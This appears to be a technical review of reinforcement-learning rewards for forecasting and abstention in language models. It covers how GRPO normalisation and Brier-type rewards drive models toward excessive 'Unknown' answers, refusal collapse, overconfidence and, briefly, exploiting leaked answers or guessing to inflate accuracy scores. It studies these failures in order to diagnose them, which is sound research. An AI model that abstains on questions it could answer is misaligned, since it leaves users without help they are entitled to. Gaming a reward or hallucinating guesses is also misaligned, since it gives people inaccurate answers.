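Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own adjustable probability of guessing, a weak enough penalty would leave the model answering where m is positive and abstaining where it is negative. But questions share parameters, so a model can give up even on questions where guessing would increase its expected reward. When the average attempt loses reward, lowering the overall tendency to answer raises the average reward, which can also make the model abstain on questions it would get right.

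The researchers tested the idea with a reward for abstaining and a fixed penalty for wrong answers. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering 500 held-out questions of the first kind fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave this result. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

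The experiment is good evidence that losses on hard questions can spread to easy ones. It is weaker evidence about "Unknown" under the shifted Brier reward, because the researchers built the mixture so that answering everything lost reward, restricted the first word of each response to a choice between answering and refusing, and did not test confidence stated in words. Qwen3-8B's starting average of −0.009 barely meets the condition that attempts lose reward on average. With the accuracy bonus, the condition fails by a wide margin.

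### One group of eight responses

As a hypothetical example, suppose a group contains six guesses at 10% confidence, each with an independent 10% chance of being correct, and two "Unknown" answers at 0%. If we ignore clipping, the KL penalty and format penalties, and assume the update can change only the choice between guessing and "Unknown", the net push towards guessing is the sum of the six guesses' advantages.

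| Group | Correct guess | Each wrong guess | Each "Unknown" | Net push towards guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correct guess, either reward | – | −0.0025 | 0.0075 | −0.015 |
| One correct, shifted Brier | 0.1725 | −0.0275 | −0.0175 | 0.035 |
| One correct, accuracy bonus | 1.0475 | −0.1525 | −0.1425 | 0.285 |
| No correct guess, either reward, normalised | – | −0.58 | 1.73 | −3.46 |
| One correct, shifted Brier, normalised | 2.64 | −0.42 | −0.27 | 0.54 |
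| One correct, accuracy bonus, normalised | 2.65 | −0.39 | −0.36 | 0.72 |

About 53% of such groups contain no correct guess, so most groups favour "Unknown" under both rewards. Without standard-deviation normalisation, the groups with a correct guess outweigh those without one. The average push towards guessing, taken over every possible number of correct guesses, is 0.015 under shifted Brier and exactly eleven times as large, 0.165, with the bonus.

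Normalisation reverses the direction. A group with no correct guess now has a push of −3.46, although its rewards differ by only 0.01. One correct guess gives a push of only 0.54 or 0.72 in the other direction, far too little to offset it. The average push is −1.53 under shifted Brier and −1.45 with the bonus, so it favours "Unknown" in both cases and the bonus makes hardly any difference.

Assuming that guesses are independent is optimistic for forecasting, where a model may write the same name six times. All six are then right or wrong together, and 90% of groups contain no correct answer. The average pushes stay at 0.015 and 0.165 without normalisation, but with normalisation the push is −2.77 under both rewards.

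Even without normalisation, if the six guesses are overconfident and state 60%, the average push is −0.36 under shifted Brier and −0.21 with the bonus. The bonus therefore doesn't stop a badly overconfident model from drifting towards "Unknown", but it makes the return to guessing much stronger once the model states a sensible confidence.

### How normalisation erases the size of a reward

The reversal follows from a general property of groups with only two distinct rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives this property. Let a fraction ρ of the responses earn the higher reward H, and the rest earn the lower reward L.

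1. The average reward is ρH + (1 − ρ)L.
2. The standard deviation is (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)).
3. Subtracting the average from H leaves (1 − ρ)(H − L), and subtracting it from L leaves −ρ(H − L).
4. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L. The advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower.

The normalised advantages depend only on how many responses earned each reward. In the group of eight with no correct guess, two responses earn 0 and six earn −0.01, so ρ is one quarter and the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same if wrong guesses earned −1. He and colleagues encountered this problem while training a model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. A higher target meant a larger penalty for errors, but most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the normalised advantages seldom reflected the size of the penalty.

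When the model states many different confidences within a group, the group contains more than two distinct reward values, and the cancellation is only partial. Normalisation preserves the relative differences between the rewards but removes their overall scale, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the normalised advantages unchanged.

When just one response in a group of eight is a guess, its normalised advantage is 2.65 if it earns more than "Unknown" and −2.65 if it earns less. Training then favours guessing only if the guess is right more than half the time. Che and colleagues derive this result for rewarded abstention, where it can make a model answer too often. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but normalisation lowers the effective threshold to 50% when answers are rare. Under shifted Brier, the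 same distortion makes the model abstain too often, because training should reinforce an honest guess at any p above zero.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the groups that arise early in this kind of training, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with attempts, those with no correct answer were the most common. In these groups, any abstention reward above that for a wrong answer gives abstaining a positive normalised advantage. They call the result an "abstention trap" because learning stops once all the responses to a question are abstentions. Under the correctness-only reward, wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so these groups have no effect.

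Normalisation can give hard questions more weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes it as causing a "question-level difficulty bias", because it weights questions differently. For correctness-only rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weight on an improvement as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1%, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. In the group of eight, normalisation does harm because it also magnifies the small reward advantage of "Unknown" over a wrong guess.

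### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Normalisation also distorts the stated probability when the event is fixed. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the log score. They compared original GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without normalisation, PPO (which trains a critic), and RLOO (which compares each response with the average of the others in its group).

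Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability of yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was only a table of adjustable preferences over 99 answers, from 1% to 99%, for each category. Original GRPO moved to 99% wherever the true probability was above one half and to 1% wherever it was below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without normalisation, 0.002 for RLOO and 0.005 for PPO. All four methods had the same accuracy, 75%, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes. Changing how strictly the methods clipped their updates made almost no difference.

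In the second experiment, which used real biological data, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in others. The researchers balanced the data between strong effects and no clear effect, and tested the model on genes whose perturbations were not in its training data. The calibration error was 0.292 with original GRPO and 0.036 without normalisation. Accuracy was again nearly equal, at 67% and 68%. The researchers evaluated original GRPO at the same late stage as the other methods, although its validation reward had begun to fall early. The comparison therefore reflects its performance late in training rather than its best checkpoint.

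Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group say 70% and half say 90%. Under the pure Brier reward, the 90% forecasts score 0.08 better if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it does not. On average they score 0.04 worse, so training should favour 70%. But because the group has only two distinct rewards, normalisation turns both gaps into advantages of 1 and −1, and the larger loss counts no more than the smaller gain. The 90% forecasts score higher seven times in ten, so training reinforces their overconfidence.

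In Bereket and Leskovec's general explanation, normalisation divides the rewards by one standard deviation when the event happens and by another when it does not. Once most forecasts are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so that case gets less weight. The forecasts then become more extreme, which makes the imbalance worse. They found the same pattern in the advantages calculated for a Brier reward, but did not train a model with that reward.

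*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. In very large groups, normalised training behaves as if each outcome's probability were proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. In the example above, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.16, so training pushes the forecast towards about 90% when the true probability is 70%. With several outcomes, normalisation can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. When Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air, normalisation worsened its probability scores but largely did not change how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct.

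Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained with the pure Brier reward on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With original GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without normalisation, 7.9% were within ten points of either extreme. *EmoCaliber* (2025), on recognising emotions in images, likewise reports confidences bunched above 90% under standard GRPO. Its remedy was to drop normalisation and change the reward at the same time, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

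An open-ended guess with p = 0.1 is probably wrong, so the same process pushes its stated confidence down towards 0%. Under shifted Brier, a name given at 0% confidence earns no more than "Unknown", so a model that has drifted this far no longer has an incentive to give a name. With the accuracy bonus, a correct name still earns a point at 0% confidence.

Dropping normalisation also causes problems. Turtel and colleagues found that some of their model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments, and they added penalties to discourage this. *GDPO* (2026) reports a worse failure in training a small model to call software tools. Without normalisation, average accuracy was 29.3% instead of 30.2%, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76.3% to zero. Formatting matters in forecasting too, because the reward usually includes a penalty for an answer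 or probability that the program cannot read.

Chandak and colleagues did not use normalisation, so it cannot explain the "Unknown" answers they observed. Their setup should have pushed the model weakly in the right direction when its guess was calibrated. The remaining explanations are that the model started out overconfident, that "Unknown" answers spread from one question to another, and that the push was too weak to matter. Their comparison of the two rewards cannot separate these explanations, because the accuracy bonus helps with all three.

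### Scoring rules that reward effort

Economists have studied a related weakness of proper scoring rules. All strictly proper rules make honesty the best policy, but they differ in how strongly they reward a forecaster for gathering information. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, whose work forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), consider an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. She can flip it as often as she likes today, at a fixed cost per flip, and stops when another flip is no longer worth the cost. They define an index of her final forecast's expected error under a given rule, and find the rule that minimizes it.

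In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu model a forecaster who chooses only whether to make an effort. When scores must stay within fixed limits, the rule with the strongest incentive is V-shaped: an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the forecast, forms two straight lines that meet at a point. A quadratic rule such as the Brier score gives a smooth curve instead, and they show that its incentive can be much weaker than that of the best rule.

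An example shows the shortfall near p = 0. Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being correct, and that research would change this to either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. Under shifted Brier, the research raises the expected reward from 0.01 to 0.02. Under a single threshold test at 10%, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.8 for abstaining, it raises the expected reward from −0.8 to −0.7. This gain is ten times as large, although both rules keep rewards between −1 and 1. Shifted Brier averages such tests over all thresholds, and the research helps only with those below 20%. However, the single test rewards only knowing which side of 10% the probability lies on, so it gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 20% from 90%.

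These results apply only partly to open-ended questions, because the economists' forecaster cannot change the event she is forecasting. Flipping the coin today tells her more about it but does not make it more likely to land heads tomorrow. An accuracy bonus paid whenever the coin lands heads would not affect how hard she works. But a model that writes its own answer can reason further to find a better one. If this raises its chance of being correct from 2% to 10%, the expected reward rises by 0.0096 under shifted Brier and by 0.0896 with the bonus.

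## Training experiments on forecasting questions

The figure of about 40% "Unknown" answers comes from a single comparison, in which Chandak and colleagues trained one model on the same news questions with three rewards. Other groups have trained forecasters with Brier, log and market-based rewards, but mostly on questions that list the possible outcomes and give the model no field for writing "Unknown".

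### From news articles to training questions

Chandak and colleagues began with 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including Forbes, CNN and the Hindustan Times. They used the language model DeepSeek-v3 to write three questions per article, about 745,000 in all. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected 60% of these, most often because the article did not settle the answer beyond doubt, and picked the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained text that revealed the answer. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote that text, and the researchers used a text search to discard any question that still contained its answer. Removing questions that had numeric answers or resolved before 2024 left 52,183. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places.

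Cleaning the questions had a large effect on training. Training on 30,000 of the original questions made Qwen3-8B a worse forecaster, perhaps because the model learned to exploit leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully cleaned questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, puts this finding first in its title and abstract, though it still presents the reward as an improvement.

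Each training prompt contained a question, its background and resolution criteria, and up to five passages from a news archive, none later than a month before the resolution date. It also contained a scoring rule and instructions to give a "best guess" and maximise the score, but did not list abstention as an option. The format penalty may still have favoured "Unknown" over other ways of not answering, because a response lost a full point if the program could not read its answer or probability, while "Unknown" at 0% was readable and lost no points.

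### Three rewards on the same questions

The researchers compared the rewards on 207 validation questions, which they made from Guardian articles published in July 2025. The training questions came from a different outlet and an earlier period.

Under the correctness-only reward, accuracy rose, but the average shifted Brier score was negative, so the model would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time. Under the shifted Brier reward, accuracy rose less, and the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding the accuracy bonus to the shifted Brier reward reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and increased accuracy, while the validation Brier score stayed the same.

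Chandak and colleagues call the second reward "Only Brier score", but it is the shifted Brier reward, or RLCR, which already includes a point for a correct answer. RLCR therefore produced the "Unknown" answers, not the pure Brier reward, as the label might suggest. The reward that nearly eliminated those answers rewards correctness twice. The comparison did not include pure Brier on open-ended questions, where theory predicts that it would favour "Unknown" much more strongly.

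The paper describes the accuracy bonus in one place as best on both measures and in another as matching the shifted reward's Brier score. We would expect the Brier scores to be nearly tied. Reducing "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4% adds guesses in about 36% of samples. If each of these guesses has a 10% chance of being correct and the model reports that probability, accuracy rises by 3.6 percentage points, but the average shifted Brier score rises by only 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0036. Even if the chance is 20%, the gains are 7.2 points and about 0.014, so a developer who tracked only the Brier score would hardly notice that a model had stopped guessing.

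In examples from training on these questions, the trained model guessed with low confidence instead of answering "Unknown". In one example, the model was asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, it answered South Korea with 85% confidence. After 400 steps it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and after 800 steps its answer was still wrong, but its confidence had fallen to 30%. When asked what name the next pope would take, the trained model answered "Pius" with 10% confidence, but the correct answer was Leo XIV.

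Chandak and colleagues list the last of these among the model's systematic failures, because the model guessed from general knowledge when it could have acknowledged that the articles did not contain the answer. This criticism is in tension with their choice of reward, because they added the accuracy bonus to keep the model guessing on questions like this, and a wrong guess made with 10% confidence lowers the reward by only 0.01.

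### What the comparison leaves open

Chance in which questions were selected cannot explain the gap between 40% and 4%. If both shares come from the validation set, the standard error of the larger one is about 3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. If "Unknown" answers persist once they are common, a small difference early in training could grow into a large one, and a second run with the same reward might produce a different share of them. Chandak and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for this comparison. The compute required is a likely reason, since their final training run took about 1,000 H100 hours and the whole project about 20,000.

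They also did not measure exploration directly, and they only hypothesize that the shifted reward discouraged it. To test this, one could track how many different names the model samples per question during training, and how many groups of eight contain at least one correct answer. If the hypothesis is right, both numbers should fall under the shifted reward before accuracy stops improving. It would also help to know how often Qwen3-8B wrote "Unknown" before training, which the paper does not report.

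The accuracy bonus enlarges the rewards, makes a correct name given at 0% confidence worth more than "Unknown", and reduces the penalty for overconfident attempts. Doubling the shifted Brier reward instead would have isolated the effect of larger rewards. Testing a smaller bonus, such as 0.2, would have shown how large the bonus needs to be, but the researchers tried only a bonus of 1. They ran all their ablations on Qwen3-8B.

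How much the model lost by answering "Unknown" also depends on which questions received that answer. If the best guess on most of them had a 1% chance of being correct, the model lost very little. The higher accuracy with the bonus suggests that the chance was better on at least some of them, but a question-by-question comparison would be needed to confirm this.

### Binary questions in the training data

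In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues kept the number of questions the same and varied their format. They trained Qwen3-8B on binary questions from the prediction market Manifold, on open-ended questions from Forbes articles, or on an equal mixture of the two. They then tested each model on the open-ended validation set.

| Training questions | Average shifted Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | −0.009 |
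| 20,000 binary | 0.004 |
| 10,000 binary and 10,000 open-ended | 0.065 |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 |

Open-ended training also raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. On binary questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, however, training on open-ended questions alone did not help, while training on binary questions or the mixture improved both accuracy and the Brier score.

The average score on open-ended questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086, and nearly half of that gain did not require better forecasting. If the untrained model had kept its answers and given each one 19.3% confidence, its average score would have been 0.193², or about 0.037. The rest of the gain must come from better answers or from telling easy questions apart from hard ones.

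The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of format, because the two sources also differ in topic and age. The Manifold questions span five years, so Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may include many of the outcomes. Recalling an outcome earns the same reward as predicting it, so training on these questions could make the model better at recall than at forecasting.

For their final model, the researchers added 2,000 binary Metaculus questions to the 52,000 open-ended ones and scored forecasts on them with the Brier score alone, which is harmless when the question specifies the event. The model states only the probability of yes, so there is no separate answer to reward with a bonus. A designer could add a point for a probability on the correct side of 50% and the reward would remain proper, but on a close question this point would depend mostly on luck. The researchers found it crucial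 to batch the binary questions separately. Mixed in at random, they would have made up fewer than ten of the 256 questions in a batch.

### A 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions

Turtel and colleagues trained only on yes-or-no questions and used the Brier score alone as the reward while they varied the training algorithm. Their model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,000 questions from Polymarket, chose a random date for each between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. Their test set contained 1,265 later questions. They used OpenAI's o3 to find and exclude any whose headlines revealed what happened next.

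The researchers tried GRPO with and without standard-deviation normalisation. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The ReMax model was the most accurate of those trained on 10,000 questions. The researchers then added 100,000 machine-generated questions. In the table, lower is better in both columns, and a forecast of 50% on every question would have a Brier score of 0.25.

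| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, enlarged set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without normalisation, enlarged set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The combined ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model. Part of this advantage may come from combining seven forecasts, which usually lowers the Brier score however the models were trained. GRPO without normalisation scored almost as well, but its advantage over o1 was not statistically significant. Every model was much less accurate than the market price.

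Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their data and found no notable difference between chronological and random order. Turtel and colleagues' results show that a pure Brier reward can improve both accuracy and calibration when the question specifies the event, but not whether it was the best choice, because they did not compare rewards.

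### The price of a missing forecast

A model asked to forecast a binary event may fail to give a probability, so the designer has to decide how to score that response. Turtel and colleagues describe a strict rule that scores a missing forecast −1, the same as a forecast that is completely certain and wrong, and a soft rule that scores it −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. They present the strict rule as the one for training and the soft rule as an evaluation measure, but they also describe the soft rule as a training reward and credit it with avoiding training collapse.

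The soft rule can make silence pay. Suppose an event has probability p and the model states q.

1. The forecast earns −(q − p)² − p(1 − p) on average.
2. A missing forecast earns −0.25.
3. Because 0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)², the missing forecast earns more exactly when (q − p)² is greater than (p − 0.5)².

Abstaining therefore scores better on average than any forecast that is farther from the true probability than 50% is. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and the model states 80%, its forecast averages −0.28, compared with −0.25 for abstaining. A calibrated model never gains by abstaining, because its forecasts average −0.25 at worst.

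The shifted Brier reward can also favor abstention by an overconfident model, but it does so when every available answer is unlikely to be correct, rather than when the question is close to a toss-up, as under the soft rule. A model that states 15% for an open-ended answer with a 5% chance of being correct would do slightly better with "Unknown". On a binary question, the same overstatement averages about −0.06 under pure Brier, far better than the −0.25 for silence.

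The soft rule gives a missing forecast the same reward as a forecast of 50%, so it doesn't raise the best reward available. But a model that states 50% can improve by small steps, to 55% or 45%, while a model that gives no forecast must first produce a readable one. The soft rule also distorts evaluation. If a model's forecasts on one type of question have an average Brier score of 0.30, its overall score improves when it stops answering them, because a missing forecast scores 0.25.

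The strict rule removes the temptation, at the price of a weaker lesson about forecasting. Suppose that an event happens and a group of four responses contains forecasts of 70%, 60% and 50% and one missing forecast. Without normalisation, the advantages are:

| Response | Strict rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.285 | 0.0975 |
| 60% | 0.215 | 0.0275 |
| 50% | 0.125 | −0.0625 |
| Missing | −0.625 | −0.0625 |

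Under the strict rule, training reinforces all three forecasts because they are readable, even the least informative one. Under the soft rule, training discourages both the 50% forecast and the missing one. The strict rule therefore makes most sense early in training, when many responses are unreadable. Its side effect of reinforcing uninformative forecasts disappears once unreadable responses are rare.

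*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting tasks, extends the soft rule to questions with several outcomes. It scores an unusable forecast as if it gave every outcome the same probability, which results in a Brier score of 1 − 1/K for K outcomes. For two outcomes, this is 0.5 when the squared errors are summed over both, equivalent to 0.25 on the scale above.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search the web and forecast binary events with the reward 1 − (q − a)², where q is the forecast probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The added 1 makes no difference when GRPO compares one forecast with another, so for that purpose the reward is equivalent to the pure Brier reward, −(q − a)². But the constant would matter if a designer gave missing forecasts 0, as programmers often do by default, because 0 is the lowest possible score under this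 reward and the highest under pure Brier.

### Training on outcomes or on market prices

A single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.07 more than a forecast of 60% under pure Brier when the event happens, and 0.13 less when it does not. The 70% forecast scores 0.01 more on average, but it would take about 340 such events for that lead to reach two standard errors.

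Scoring forecasts against prediction market prices instead of outcomes avoids the noise. If the market price is 70%, the better forecast is ahead by 0.01 every time. However, if the price is wrong, the model learns the wrong probability. At a price of 65% the two forecasts tie, and at 60% the worse one scores better. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias, and point out that prices can reflect thin trading and herd behaviour.

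Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, studied the noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One reward compared the model's answer with the correct number. A second treated the correct number as a percentage, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and compared the model's answer with 100 or 0. A third rewarded only the right format. After training, the model gave the correct number about 75% of the time under the first reward, 65% under the second and 67.5% under the third. Levy concludes that random outcomes usually did harm. The evidence for this is thin, because the second reward's result is about one standard deviation below the format-only result, but the advantage of training on the correct numbers is clear.

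Levy then trained Qwen2.5 models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, using a log score against the market price. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its average score from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model without this training, scored −0.62. The test measured agreement with the market, which the training rewarded, so it does not show that the small model would predict actual outcomes better.

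When Levy trained on outcomes instead, the models consistently settled on 50% for every question. As in the "Unknown" result, they stopped giving informative answers, but here the reward did not favour doing so. Under pure Brier, a forecaster with any information about an event scores better on average by using it than by stating 50%. Levy attributes the result to noise in the outcomes, but this experiment also took its questions from Manifold and Metaculus and required the models to look up their own information in old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a later note, Levy regrets using standard-deviation normalisation and says it weakens the outcome-based results. Normalisation alone probably did not cause the models to settle on 50%, since in other experiments it pushed forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The 14-billion-parameter model that Turtel and colleagues trained on outcomes did improve,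 so noise in the outcomes does not always prevent learning.

### Brier and log rewards with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and give a probability for every listed outcome of an event. They used 1,028 Polymarket events and asked for forecasts on several dates before each event resolved. The reward was the negative Brier score, summed over the outcomes, plus a penalty for bad formatting. On 230 later events, the average Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. With only one date per event, the Brier score was 0.668.

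They also trained with the log score, and ran both rewards with and without standard-deviation normalisation. Normalisation harmed the forecasts in the same way under both rewards, mainly by making them too extreme, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one scoring rule. The experiment is weaker evidence about which rule is the better reward, because they designed it to compare the two ways of computing advantages under each rule.

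Log rewards also need a limit in practice to keep the penalty finite. Ye and colleagues set a minimum probability, and Levy set a minimum reward of −5. With either limit, rounding a very small probability down to zero adds no penalty, so the rule is no longer exactly proper at the extremes. *Do Your Own Research* cites the Brier score's bounded penalty, which makes updates less noisy, as one reason for choosing it.

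Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of Chandak and colleagues. On the same 230 events, the resulting model had a Brier score of 0.765, slightly worse than the untrained model and close to the 0.771 for giving every outcome equal probability. The confidence intervals overlap widely. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on articles chosen in advance weakens the method, because the trained model made fewer searches than the untrained one, with 8.3 tool calls per forecast against 12.4. This comparison does not test the "Unknown" answers, because the test listed the possible outcomes. The training questions in Levy's experiments and in those of Ye and colleagues also listed them, so none of this work repeats the original reward comparison.

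Training with the Brier reward mainly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Ye and colleagues showed this by saving the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and giving both sets to several models that could not search. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. It was still better by 0.035 when neither model had any articles.

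Correcting a model's probabilities afterwards is simpler and might achieve some of this. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a separate program that made such corrections outperformed training the model specifically for forecasting. They call for comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget. On open-ended questions, the correction is limited because it can change the confidence attached to "Unknown" but can't replace that answer with a name.

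## Training experiments in which "I don't know" earns its own reward

Researchers who reward abstention want a model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. They use much the same training methods as the forecasting researchers, and some of their models also stopped answering altogether.

### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models make up facts partly because developers score them on tests that don't penalize errors. Under correctness-only scoring, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Some answer must be correct, so at least one candidate always has a positive probability, and abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

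Their remedy is the threshold test introduced earlier, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, with the threshold t stated in the question itself. The expected score for answering works out to (p − t)/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, where the penalty is 3 points, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and one with a 60% chance averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should give the first and withhold the second. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

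A designer can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that awarding 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive as an error penalty. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version.

Stating the penalty in the prompt has some effect even without training. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5's average score with a 1-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the scoring. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four frontier models tested averaged below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even less effect in *Honesty over Accuracy*, where 11 models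 answering mathematical, medical and scientific questions typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with a 100-point penalty for errors.

### Training with a fixed penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows results on CRAG's test questions for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents.

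| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The TruthRL model's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than that of the model trained to treat abstention as an error, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. The answers it withheld were therefore mostly wrong, so abstaining was the right choice at a 50% threshold.

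Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. The model abstained 15.4% of the time with the negative reward and 33.7% with the positive one. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the highest "truthfulness", defined as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But this measure also implies a 50% threshold, so it naturally favours the model trained for that threshold. If each error lost 3 points, as it should at a 75% threshold, the model with the positive reward would score higher, with an average of 0.03 against −0.02.

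The results are less encouraging on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the TruthRL version of Llama without retrieved documents answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The model with no incentive to abstain answered twice as many correctly, at 16.4%. TruthRL's reward made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above one half, but just a third of the TruthRL model's answers were right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

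Mohamadi and colleagues used a similar reward but trained a separate model for each penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The threshold is λ/(1 + λ). They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, and tested it on 2,538 others.

| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
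| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 cut errors by nearly half and lowered correct answers by one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut errors by another 3.5 points but lowered correct answers by about 25 points. Around 88% of the additional answers withheld would have been right, just below the 91% threshold for answering, so the model was roughly following its incentive. Whether it abstained too often depends on whether an error is really ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

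### When training collapses into refusal

Some models abstained far more than their reward justified. Mohamadi and colleagues used GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation to train Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which every inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

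Abstaining on everything earns an average reward of 0, but the model trained with an error penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when the researchers rescored it with a penalty of 20. Training with the higher penalty therefore failed to find a much better policy. The theory of learning predicts this failure when early attempts are heavily penalized and the model then stops sampling them. The format rule may have contributed, because it deducted half the error penalty for a malformed or overlong response. At λ = 20 this deduction was 10 points, and a brief "I don't know" avoided it.

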